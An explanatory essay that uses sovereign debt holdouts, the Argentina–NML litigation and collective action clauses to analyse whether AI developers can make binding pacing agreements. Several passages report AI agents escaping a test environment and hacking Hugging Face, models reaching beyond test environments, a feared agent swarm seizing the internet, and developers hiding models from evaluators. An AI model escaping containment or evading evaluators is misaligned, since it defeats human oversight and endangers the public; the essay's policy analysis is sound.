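# Creditor holdouts and what debt restructuring can teach about binding agreements between AI developers

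## How holdout creditors profit from refusing a debt deal

A holdout creditor is a lender that refuses to join a deal to reduce a borrower's debt, hoping to collect more than the lenders who accept it. The problem arises whenever a borrower owes many lenders more than it can pay. The lenders as a group do best if they all take a loss, since a borrower in collapse usually pays back even less, but each lender does better if only the others take the loss. Bankers and lawyers have spent decades writing contract terms to prevent holdouts. Their experience is also relevant to AI developers, because several of the companies that train the most capable models say they would slow down if their rivals did, but each stands to gain if only its rivals slow down.

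### Bonds, default and restructuring

Governments and large companies borrow much of their money by selling bonds. A bond is a tradable loan on which the borrower promises to pay interest on set dates and return the sum borrowed, the principal, on a final date. Each issue, called a series, has its own terms, and a borrower usually has several series outstanding. Holders can sell to anyone, so a government in crisis may have to bargain with people other than its original lenders. *Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (Khosa, Kissner and Newton, 2024) explains that investors generally expect a state to repay old bonds by selling new ones rather than from savings, and that the crisis comes when nobody will buy the new ones.

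A borrower that stops paying is in default. It may then propose a restructuring, a change in the debt's terms that delays payments, lowers the interest rate or cuts the principal. Most deals combine these. The haircut is the share of a claim's value that a creditor loses. A creditor who swaps a bond worth 100 for a new one worth 60 takes a haircut of 40 percent.

When a company cannot pay, a bankruptcy court can take over, pay creditors in order of legal rank, and bind a dissenting minority to a plan that enough of the others have voted for. States have no such court. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund (2025), in *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution*, trace this to sovereign immunity, the doctrine that one state's courts cannot try another state without its consent, and to the lack of any central court above states. The United States in 1976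 and Britain in 1978 passed laws that let creditors sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, including bonds. But most of a state's property stayed out of reach, so a creditor could win its case and still collect nothing. In 2001 Anne Krueger, then second in command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), proposed something like a bankruptcy procedure for states. Governments never adopted it, partly because they would have had to give up some sovereignty.

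That leaves persuasion. The state makes an offer and each creditor decides. Under the older bonds governed by New York law, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out, changing the financial terms usually took the consent of every single holder. (Newer bonds mostly contain collective action clauses, which let a set majority of holders change the payment terms for all.)

### Ten creditors and one debtor

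Suppose a debtor owes ten creditors 10 each and can pay 60 at most. If all ten accept a 40 percent haircut, each gets 6. If the deal collapses, each gets 3. If one creditor refuses and the debtor pays it the full 10 to settle its claim, the other nine share the remaining 50 and get 5.56 each. With *k* holdouts paid in full, each acceptor gets (60 − 10*k*) / (10 − *k*).

| Holdouts | Left for the acceptors | Each acceptor gets | Each holdout gets |
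|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6.00 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 5.56 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 4.29 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.00 | 10, if the deal survived |

The debtor pays 60 in every row, so the holdouts' gain comes from the other creditors. One holdout costs each of the nine acceptors only 0.44, which is too little to justify abandoning the deal. With four holdouts, the acceptors would still rather settle, because they would each get 3.33, compared with 3 if the deal collapsed. With five, they would get only 2 each, so they would rather let the deal collapse, and then every creditor, including the holdouts, gets 3.

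A creditor deciding whether to refuse therefore has to guess how many others will refuse. If three or fewer others refuse, it gets 10 by refusing and between 4.29 and 6 by joining. If exactly four others refuse, its own refusal would make the deal fail and leave it with 3, while joining would get it 3.33. An outcome with four holdouts and six acceptors is therefore stable, because none of the ten gains by switching sides. But nothing determines which four refuse. Each creditor would rather get 10 as a holdout than 3.33 as an acceptor, so each has a reason to let the others sign first. If five of them wait too long, the deal fails and all ten get 3.

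Holdouts in the example are sure of their 10, but refusal is usually a bet. Suppose accepting is worth 1 − *h* per unit of claim, where *h* is the haircut, and refusing brings full payment with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Leaving out delay and legal fees, refusal is the better bet whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *h*. A holdout needs a better than 60 percent chance of winning at a 40 percent haircut, but only a better than 30 percent chance at a 70 percent haircut. Real deals show a similar pattern. In *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds*, Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2021) collected data on 418 bonds in 23 restructurings since 1994 and found that a haircut 25 percentage points larger was associated with a holdout rate about 9 points higher. Most of that association came from differences between bonds in the same restructuring, which makes it harder to attribute to some countries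 having angrier creditors.

A holdout's profit also depends on what it paid for its claim. Khosa and colleagues describe funds that buy defaulted bonds at a fraction of face value, planning never to join a restructuring. In the example, a fund that bought a claim of 10 for 3 gets its money back even if the deal collapses. It doubles its money by accepting and more than triples it by winning in full. The original lender, who paid 10, loses money unless it wins in full. Funds like this usually want the restructuring to succeed without them, because a borrower that has shed most of its debt is better able to pay them.

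Here, a holdout is a party that never joined a deal, and defection means breaking a deal after joining it. Suppose all ten creditors promise not to sue while the lawyers draft the new terms, and in the third month one of them sues anyway and collects 10. The other nine are left with 5.56 each, exactly as if it had held out from the start. But they can take it to court for breaking its promise, and the contract could have set a penalty for leaving. They have no contract with a creditor that never signed. An AI company that stays out of an agreed pause is a holdout, while one that signs and goes on training in secret has defected, and a penalty clause could apply only to the second company.

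### Argentina and NML Capital

The best-known holdout case involved bonds that Argentina began issuing in 1994 under New York law. To make them easier to sell, Argentina promised that its payment obligations on them would always rank at least equally with its other foreign debt. Lawyers call this a pari passu clause, from the Latin for "on an equal footing". In December 2001, during an economic collapse, Argentina suspended payments on more than $80 billion of debt, then the largest default in history.

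Argentina then made no real attempt to negotiate for three years, although one committee represented about half of the private foreign debt. In January 2005 it published an offer of new bonds worth 25 to 29 cents for each dollar of the old ones. The prospectus warned that anyone who refused might never see another payment. The economy minister said he would consider the default cured if acceptance exceeded 50 percent (Porzecanski, 2016, *The Origins of Argentina's Litigation and Arbitration Saga, 2002-2016*). Three weeks into the offer, the government sent congress a bill, soon known as the Lock Law, that would forbid the government to reopen the exchange or settle with anyone who stayed out. The bill was meant to push *p*, the holdout's chance of being paid, towards zero.

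Holders of 76 percent of the debt accepted Argentina's 2005 offer, compared with an average of 95 percent in 34 sovereign bond restructurings between 1997 and early 2013. In 2010 Argentina suspended the Lock Law and opened a second exchange on slightly worse terms. About two-thirds of the remaining holdouts accepted, so they had waited five years for a poorer deal. The two exchanges together covered 91 to 93 percent of the debt, depending on the source. Roughly $6 billion of principal, plus interest, remained outside.

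One of the remaining holdouts was NML Capital, a Cayman Islands unit of the American hedge fund Elliott Management. NML had won eleven debt-collection cases against Argentina and collected on none of them. Argentina's courts would not recognise the New York judgments, and US law protected most of the state's property abroad. The funds once had an Argentine ship seized in Ghana. Around 2010, while still hunting for assets, NML and several others also began arguing in court that Argentina broke the equal-treatment promise each time it paid the creditors who had settled and paid the holdouts nothing.

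Argentina replied that the clause only stopped it from giving other debts a higher *legal* rank, and that it had passed no law to do that. It admitted in its own brief that "no one knows what the clause really means". In *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina*, Parker (2012), writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found two promises in the clause. The first sentence barred Argentina from issuing debt that ranked above these bonds. The second had to add something to the first, so he read it as barring Argentina from paying other bonds while refusing to pay these. He thought this reading made particular sense for a state, because no bankruptcy court decides whom a state pays first. He also held that the Lock Law put Argentina in breach even on Argentina's reading.

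The remedy mattered more than the breach. The trial judge, Thomas Griesa, ordered that whenever Argentina paid the settled creditors some percentage of what it owed them at the time, it must pay the plaintiffs the same percentage of what it owed them. The settled creditors were due only the next instalment of interest, whereas the old bonds made the whole principal payable at once on default. So if Argentina paid a $100,000 interest instalment in full, it also had to pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs in full, about $1.33 billion. The Second Circuit saw nothing unfair in this in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), since each creditor was getting what its contract promised.

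Argentina's lawyer had told the same judges that the country "would not voluntarily obey". The orders bound only Argentina, but under the ordinary rules for injunctions, anyone who knowingly helped it disobey could also be liable. That included the Bank of New York Mellon, which passed the money on to the settled creditors, and the clearing systems that handled it next. The court did not need to seize Argentine property, because the banks would not carry the payment.

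The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014, and the orders took effect. Argentina now had to pay both the holdouts and the holders of its new bonds, or pay neither. It chose to pay neither, partly because the new bonds entitled their holders to share in any better offer made later to the holdouts, and it feared that paying NML in full would reopen the whole debt. From July 2014 it was in default to the creditors who had accepted its terms. The judges had little sympathy for these creditors because the 2005 prospectus had warned them that litigation might interfere with their payments.

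Other creditors followed their example, and by October 2015 plaintiffs in 49 more lawsuits had won the same order, bringing the total to 62 (Griesa, 2016, *Old Castle holdings ltd. v. The Republic of Argentina*). The deadlock ended after Mauricio Macri won the presidency in November 2015, having promised to settle and get the country back into the bond market. In February 2016 his government offered any remaining holdout its principal plus 50 percent. It offered those with court orders the full amount of their judgments less 30 percent, or less 27.5 percent if they signed quickly. The four largest holdouts settled a little later for $4.653 billion, or 75 percent of their full judgments, according to Fortune's *Argentina Has Finally Settled Its 14-Year Debt Battle* (2016). Griesa agreed to lift his orders once congress repealed the Lock Law and the creditors who had signed by the end of February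 had been paid. In April Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used $9.3 billion of it to pay holdouts, according to its report to US regulators (Republic of Argentina, 2016).

*How Hedge Funds Held Argentina for Ransom*, a Committee on Global Thought piece critical of the funds, estimates that NML earned about 1,500 percent on what it paid for its bonds. The return was so high because NML bought the bonds at low prices and New York law adds 9 percent interest to unpaid claims. The gain looks much smaller when compared with accepting the 2005 offer. Cruces and Samples (2016) calculated that the offer had grown to be worth about half of what litigants with 2008 judgments were claiming. If that ratio held for the four big funds, their 75 percent was about one and a half times what they would have had by accepting, before subtracting more than a decade of legal fees. A fund that can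 wait that long still has a good reason to refuse, but a pensioner who needs the money sooner does not.

Future holdouts may not be able to use the same strategy. In December 2016 the New York court ruled that Argentina could pay the creditors who had settled that year without breaching its promise to those who had not. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Sovereign Debt Litigation* (2017), the court added that even a breach would justify an injunction only in extraordinary circumstances.

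### Do holdouts protect other creditors?

The argument so far assumes the debtor can pay only 60, as it claims, but defenders of holdouts don't take this for granted. If the debtor could really pay 80, ten creditors who trusted it would each accept 6, and it would keep the hidden 20. If one creditor instead refused and won its full 10, the debtor would pay 64 in total and the other nine would still get 6 each. The debtor could pay up to five holdouts in full before it had to pay the others less. A bankruptcy judge can investigate how much a company is able to pay, but nobody has that job for a state, so a creditor who refuses and sues is at least testing the debtor's claim.

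Argentina is the holdouts' strongest example of a debtor that could have paid more. Porzecanski, who worked on several sovereign restructurings as a Wall Street economist and writes firmly from the creditors' side, argues that by 2005 the country was more unwilling than unable to pay. Tax revenue in dollars had doubled between 2002 and 2004, and foreign reserves had risen from under $10 billion to over $20 billion in about two years. The government never updated the forecasts behind its offer to reflect the recovery, and from 2006 to 2012 the economy grew at twice the forecast rate. By the time of the lawsuit, the courts could point to reserves of more than $40 billion. Argentina could plainly have afforded a larger offer in 2005, though how much larger is debatable.

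He also thinks the size of the haircut cannot explain the lawsuits. Greece imposed a slightly bigger loss on its bondholders in 2012, 76 percent against Argentina's 71 by Moody's estimate, and none of them sued. He attributes the lawsuits to Argentina's refusal to talk and its law against settling. That explanation is plausible, but it does not show that decent treatment eliminates holdouts, since Fang and colleagues count €6.4 billion of Greek bonds whose holders stayed out of the deal.

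The defenders have more trouble justifying who gained from NML's victory. It did not improve the terms that the other creditors had accepted, and it stopped their payments from July 2014 until 2016. Argentina's people suffered too. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues report that poverty rises soon after a default, that life expectancy falls over the following decade, and that the damage grows the longer a settlement takes. Much of the delay in Argentina was the government's own choice, but the case gave it no quick way to end the default.

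So if holdouts protect anyone else, they probably protect the next borrower's creditors, who may get a fairer first offer from a government that has watched what happened to Argentina. The Second Circuit's judges made a similar argument about the value of holding borrowers to their contracts. Argentina and its supporters, including Krueger, expected instead that NML's win would lead more creditors to refuse reasonable offers. Neither prediction is easy to check, but past haircuts offer some evidence on the first. Creditors have been able to sue states over their bonds only since the 1970s, and if the threat of a lawsuit generally forced better offers, haircuts should have shrunk since then. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues cite data on more than 300 restructurings going back to the nineteenth century in which creditors' losses show no trend.

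## What AI developers have promised, and how their position differs from creditors'

A creditor can point to its bond to show what the borrower promised, but AI developers have no such document for what they have promised each other about slowing down. Their positions appear in press releases, company policies, essays and posts on X, and some of those positions have changed since 2023.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

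Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, matter most here. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extinction risks from technology, published an open letter asking them to stop training stronger models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes the lack of a pause to each company's doubt that the others would follow.

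The companies' first joint promises were much milder. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies promised more security testing, better protection of their models, watermarks on AI-made images and sound, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023) and Apple joined the following July (White House, 2024), which made sixteen. None of them promised to limit how fast it built stronger models.

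President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on these promises. Trump repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025, and the administration to which the companies had made their promises was gone. By June 2026 the Trump administration had a new AI policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

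The commitments made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below limits that it set itself. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025, but several signatories had not. Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its limits, and some frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them.

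### Anthropic drops one promise and makes another

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already gone further than most developers. In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It removed that promise when it rewrote the framework in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. In the example of the ten creditors, this is like one creditor offering to take the haircut alone and then withdrawing the offer.

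On 4 June 2026 it made a conditional promise instead, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. According to Quartz (2026), the essay was written by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic did not think AI had reached full self-improvement, but warned that reaching that point might make humans more likely to lose control of AI systems.

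Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the promise. Anthropic wrote that if the right verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The systems would have to show that developers around the world had really slowed down and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. No such systems existed in June, so the promise did not require Anthropic to do anything at the time, and "expect" is a weaker commitment than "will".

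The essay also said that a pause would first require several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" to stop together, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as an extremely complex kind of arms control. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic said it would spend the following months discussing these questions with governments, researchers and other developers.

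Some doubted Anthropic's proposal. Outlook Business quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, who thought Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to use, with its upcoming share sale in mind. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the company kept racing while warning about the race. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more sympathetic and said the proposal would have seemed more far-fetched even a short time before.

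### The July statement and the September endorsements

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early copy of the list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

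The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments, which show that they agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

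Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, since a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He said pacing means that companies take long enough to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training.

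His plan had three steps, and only the first was a commitment. Anthropic promised straight away to give a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the possible agreements from easiest to hardest, as he ranked them. The easiest would ban narrow uses of AI such as making biological weapons. Next would come testing models before release, then a speed limit on self-improving AI, and finally a general slowdown or pause.

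Three rivals endorsed him the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) posted "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 pm that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 pm Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. None of the posts gave a speed or a starting date. Altman later said that progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and he promised to let in outside evaluators as Anthropic had. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

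### What they had signed by December 2026

Seventeen days after the endorsements, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It says companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor check it again, and put an independent board committee in charge of all of this (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal duties, and none of these four measures limits the pace of AI development.

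Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. A creditor would recognise the problem, because a promise to be audited is of little use if the person making it decides what the auditor may look at.

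In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI. He described the company's further steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them later. The agreement in principle of 12 September had therefore not become a contract. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) was still asking in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* what concrete steps pacing requires.

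The November essay also makes the June promise less clear. In June, Anthropic had expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Perhaps he meant an indefinite stop, or a stop without verification, but a rival deciding whether to rely on the June promise would want to know what he meant.

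### No common debtor and no shared contract

Creditors of the same borrower are connected even if they have never spoken, because the borrower owes money to all of them. It needs a deal, so it drafts the offer and can improve it if too few accept. Holders of the same bond series also share a contract, and a clause in that contract can bind a holder who objects. AI developers mostly know each other as competitors. If three of them voted to limit the pace of development, the vote would not bind a fourth, because they have no shared contract with such a clause.

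AI developers could write a binding agreement. The most detailed proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model fails stops work on that model and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, the developers sign no contract with each other, but each signs a separate one with the same auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses. The auditor would then hold every developer's promise, much as a debtor holds creditors' replies to its offer, but it would have no money to reward developers for accepting. Any such contract might also break antitrust law.

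The US government is the other obvious candidate. The July signatories appealed to it, and Trump collected the signatures in September. But the Trump administration has favoured light regulation to keep American AI ahead of China's, and it has not needed a slowdown as badly as a government in default needs its creditors to agree.

### What an outsider gains when the others comply

A creditor that holds out can win at most what its contract promises plus any interest the law adds, and a court can calculate that sum. Nobody can calculate what a developer would gain by continuing while its rivals slow down. It may gain customers, staff and a technical lead, and if AI is speeding up its own development, that lead could grow without further effort.

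The cooperating developers' initial lead limits how much progress they can give up without falling behind an outsider. If they are *L* months ahead and drop to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, while the outsider moves at the developers' old speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, and the outsider catches up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. With a six-month lead, that takes six months if they stop completely, 12 months at half speed, and 30 months at 80 percent of normal speed. In all three cases they have given up six months of progress by then.

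Amodei makes the same argument about China, whose developers he thinks would pull ahead if American ones slowed by more than their lead. Leaders could slow by less than their lead without being overtaken if the outsider is speeding up, and by more if it mostly copies them, because it would then have less to copy and would slow down too.

Whether a developer would take this gain depends on how much it values the gain compared with safety. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but that may be wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The table gives possible payoffs to one developer facing one rival, with higher numbers better.

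| The developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it values a lead above shared safety | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it values shared safety above a lead | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer cares more about the lead and should race whatever its rival does, since racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In what game theorists call an assurance game, a developer cares more about safety and should race only if its rival does, because slowing gives it 3 instead of 2 when the rival slows. Two such developers could settle into slowing together or racing together, and they mainly need a reliable view of what the other is doing. That view is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knew its rival had slowed would still race unless it faced a penalty.

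Anthropic's June promise implies that it is playing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do. Felstead's view is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since he sees huge incentives for participants to defect and gain market power. The promise doesn't show which view is right, because a developer that planned to race would also have good reason to make it. Creditors' motives are easier to judge, since nearly all of them want more money.

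### Who bears the harm

When a restructuring collapses, the debtor country's people suffer, but the creditors also bear much of the loss from their own refusal. Reckless AI development would mostly harm people who have no part in the decision. Felstead describes the risks as catastrophic, diffuse and "borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction".

Suppose that a slowdown would cost a developer $10 billion in profit and prevent $200 billion in expected harm, 1 percent of which would have fallen on the developer. The developer would save only $2 billion by slowing down, so it refuses, even though the world as a whole would gain $190 billion. These figures are invented, but any developer that bears a small enough share of the harm would also refuse. Extinction is the exception because a developer's owners and staff would lose everything along with everyone else, which is one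 reason to take the assurance game seriously.

The difference also affects how much reassurance a majority vote offers. If holders of 75 percent of a bond series accept a haircut, the other 25 percent can take some comfort that the majority has accepted the same loss. A vote by three of four developers for a generous speed limit offers the public much less comfort, because those developers have not accepted the same risk in any comparable sense. In remarks that Huamani and Chan quote, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised the related objection that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful companies in one country decide how fast the technology should advance.

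### How many parties there are, and how to weigh them

AI developers have an easier problem than creditors in one respect, because there are fewer of them. A government in default may not know who holds its bonds. Berkowitz counts four companies as the biggest AI developers, and their chief executives could meet in one room.

Weighing developers' votes is much harder than weighing creditors' votes. In a bond vote, a holder's votes usually depend on the principal it owns, and anyone can add up the total. Developers have no agreed unit. Suppose five developers have 40, 30, 20, 6 and 4 percent of the group's computing power, and only the two largest support a pause. Support is 40 percent if each company has one vote and 70 percent if votes follow computing power. If the company with 4 percent has the best model, neither figure measures what matters. The weights would also go out of date quickly,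 because a developer's standing can change with its next model, while a bond's principal normally stays the same between scheduled repayments.

The list of signatories changes from one agreement to the next. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the 2026 accord. Nvidia signed the accord, although its main business is selling chips to developers. Zhipu AI joined the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company signed the accord. An agreement that takes effect at 75 percent support must specify what the 75 percent is a share of, which bond lawyers have seldom found difficult.

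### Whether anyone can see a breach

When Argentina stopped paying, its creditors knew at once. Creditors can also see most refusals of an exchange offer, because the debtor counts the bonds handed in and lawsuits are public. An AI developer trains its models in its own or rented data centres and can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Scientific American notes that frontier AI depends on massive computing infrastructure, which complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. The data centres themselves are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see what a company is doing inside them.

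Amodei thinks embedding evaluators is the key step towards checking any promise about pace. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that outside audits remain voluntary and under company control until the companies set and publish the measures they are committing to. Verifying a pause is best discussed alongside standstill agreements, where creditors face a smaller version of the same problem.

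Some of the promises would be impossible to check even with perfect access. To tell whether OpenAI had broken Altman's promise of a pace "slower than it otherwise could be," an evaluator would have to know how fast the company would have moved without the promise, and OpenAI itself may not know. A promise about pace needs terms as specific as the sum and date in a bond. Felstead cites METR's estimate that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. Developers could, for example, agree to keep the doubling time above eight months. But a developer could still cheat by keeping its best model away from the testers, as a debtor might hide money before making creditors an offer.

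### Can one defector undo an AI agreement?

Debt deals can go ahead even if some creditors refuse, as Argentina's did in 2005 and Greece's in 2012. But if one frontier developer kept racing, it might overtake the others or cause the disaster they had slowed down to prevent. The debt mechanisms would then be of little use, since most are designed to get enough creditors to agree and rarely need all of them. Anthropic raised a similar worry in June, warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

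How much damage one defector does depends on where the danger comes from. Every developer running advanced models may have some chance of causing a catastrophic accident. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year at full speed and a 0.5 percent chance when they slow down, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent, if all five go at full speed, and 2.5 percent if all five slow down. If four slow down and one defects, it is 3.9 percent. The agreement still keeps about four-fifths of its benefit, so refusing to sign because of one defector would be a mistake.

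But the danger may instead come from reaching some level of capability, with most of the risk falling on whoever gets there first. In that case, if the leading developer defects, it arrives as early as it would have anyway, and the other four have given up their place without delaying the danger. If the defector is two years behind the leader, the agreement can still delay the danger by up to two years, giving researchers time to look for better safeguards.

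The evidence fits both accounts to some degree. According to Mascellino, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, which suggests that the risk exists at every developer. Amodei's fear of a swarm that could seize the internet is about models passing a certain level of capability. The objection is strong against an agreement that leaves out a leading company, but much weaker if the missing company is well behind.

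NML and its fellow plaintiffs stopped Argentina from paying the creditors who had settled, but only because a court gave them that power, which most holdouts never get.

The objection tends to leave out another difference. A creditor who exchanges its old bond gives it up, so it cannot later sue on the old terms. A developer that joins a pause keeps its chips, staff and unfinished models, and could resume training at any time. If its promise is conditional, like Anthropic's, one rival's defection may release it from the promise, and its own return to full speed may then release the next developer. Four developers that would have been better off staying slow could all be racing again within weeks of the first defection.

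## Collective action clauses: a majority vote that binds everyone

Debt lawyers' main defence against holdouts is the collective action clause (CAC), which lets a specified majority of bondholders change a bond's terms for every holder, including those who vote no or never reply. Bonds under English law have contained such clauses for about a century. New York bonds mostly left them out until 2003, and the Argentine bonds that NML bought had none, so NML could refuse the exchange however many other holders accepted.

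The clauses that New York borrowers adopted in 2003 covered one series of bonds at a time. According to Makoff's *The Case for CAC-Based Reforms*, investors were persuaded to go further only after the disruption of Argentina's lawsuits. Makoff used to manage bond votes and dreaded deals with many separate votes, because one failed vote could spoil the whole restructuring. In 2013 the US Treasury brought together officials, lawyers, investors and borrowers to write stronger clauses, which the International Capital Market Association, an industry body, announced in August 2014. The new clauses let holders of several series vote together.

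### Three ways to count a vote

The 2014 clauses give the borrower a choice of three methods.

| Method | Support needed in each series | Support needed across all series |
|---|---|---|
| Series-by-series | 75% | none |
| Two-limb | 50% | 66⅔% |
| Single-limb | none | 75% |

The percentages refer to outstanding principal, so a holder who ignores the vote counts as a no.

Suppose a government owes 500 on series A, 300 on series B and 100 on series C. One fund, which holds only series C, opposes the deal, and everyone else votes yes.

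| | Fund holds 30 of series C | Fund holds 60 of series C |
|---|---|---|
| Support in series C | 70% | 40% |
| Support across all series | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Series-by-series vote | fails in C | fails in C |
| Two-limb vote | passes | fails |
| Single-limb vote | passes | passes |

With a stake of 30, the fund blocks the series vote in C, although the votes in A and B succeed. It can't block the two-limb vote, because support in C is 70 percent, above the 50 percent floor. With 60, it pushes support in C below that floor and blocks the two-limb vote too. Neither stake blocks the single-limb vote, because at least 840 of the 900 back the deal.

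The methods also differ in how much they cost to block. Suppose the bonds trade at 30 percent of face value after the default. A fund needs to buy about 25 of principal to block the series vote in C, which costs 7.5. Blocking the two-limb vote takes about 50 of principal and costs 15. Blocking the single-limb vote takes about 225, a quarter of all the debt, and costs 67.5.

A fund can still afford to block a vote when a government has few bonds. If the government has issued only $400 million, a fund could block even a single-limb vote for about $30 million at the same price. The IMF's *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (2020) warned that small and low-income borrowers remain exposed in this way.

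### How a majority could abuse the vote

Holders of A and B own 800 of the 900 in the example. Without further rules, they could use a single-limb vote to approve a deal that paid them 80 cents on the dollar and paid the holders of C only 20. The 2014 clauses prevent this by requiring a "uniformly applicable" offer in any single-limb vote, so every holder gets the same new bond or chooses from the same menu. A two-limb vote allows different terms for different series, but the deal needs 50 percent support in each series, so a series can reject a deal that singles it out.

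A uniform offer causes unequal losses. If everyone receives the same new bond due in 2045, a holder who was about to be repaid loses more than one whose old bond was due in 2040. Fang and colleagues found that the largest and smallest haircuts within one restructuring differed by about 17 percentage points on average, and by 54 points in Argentina's 2005 exchange.

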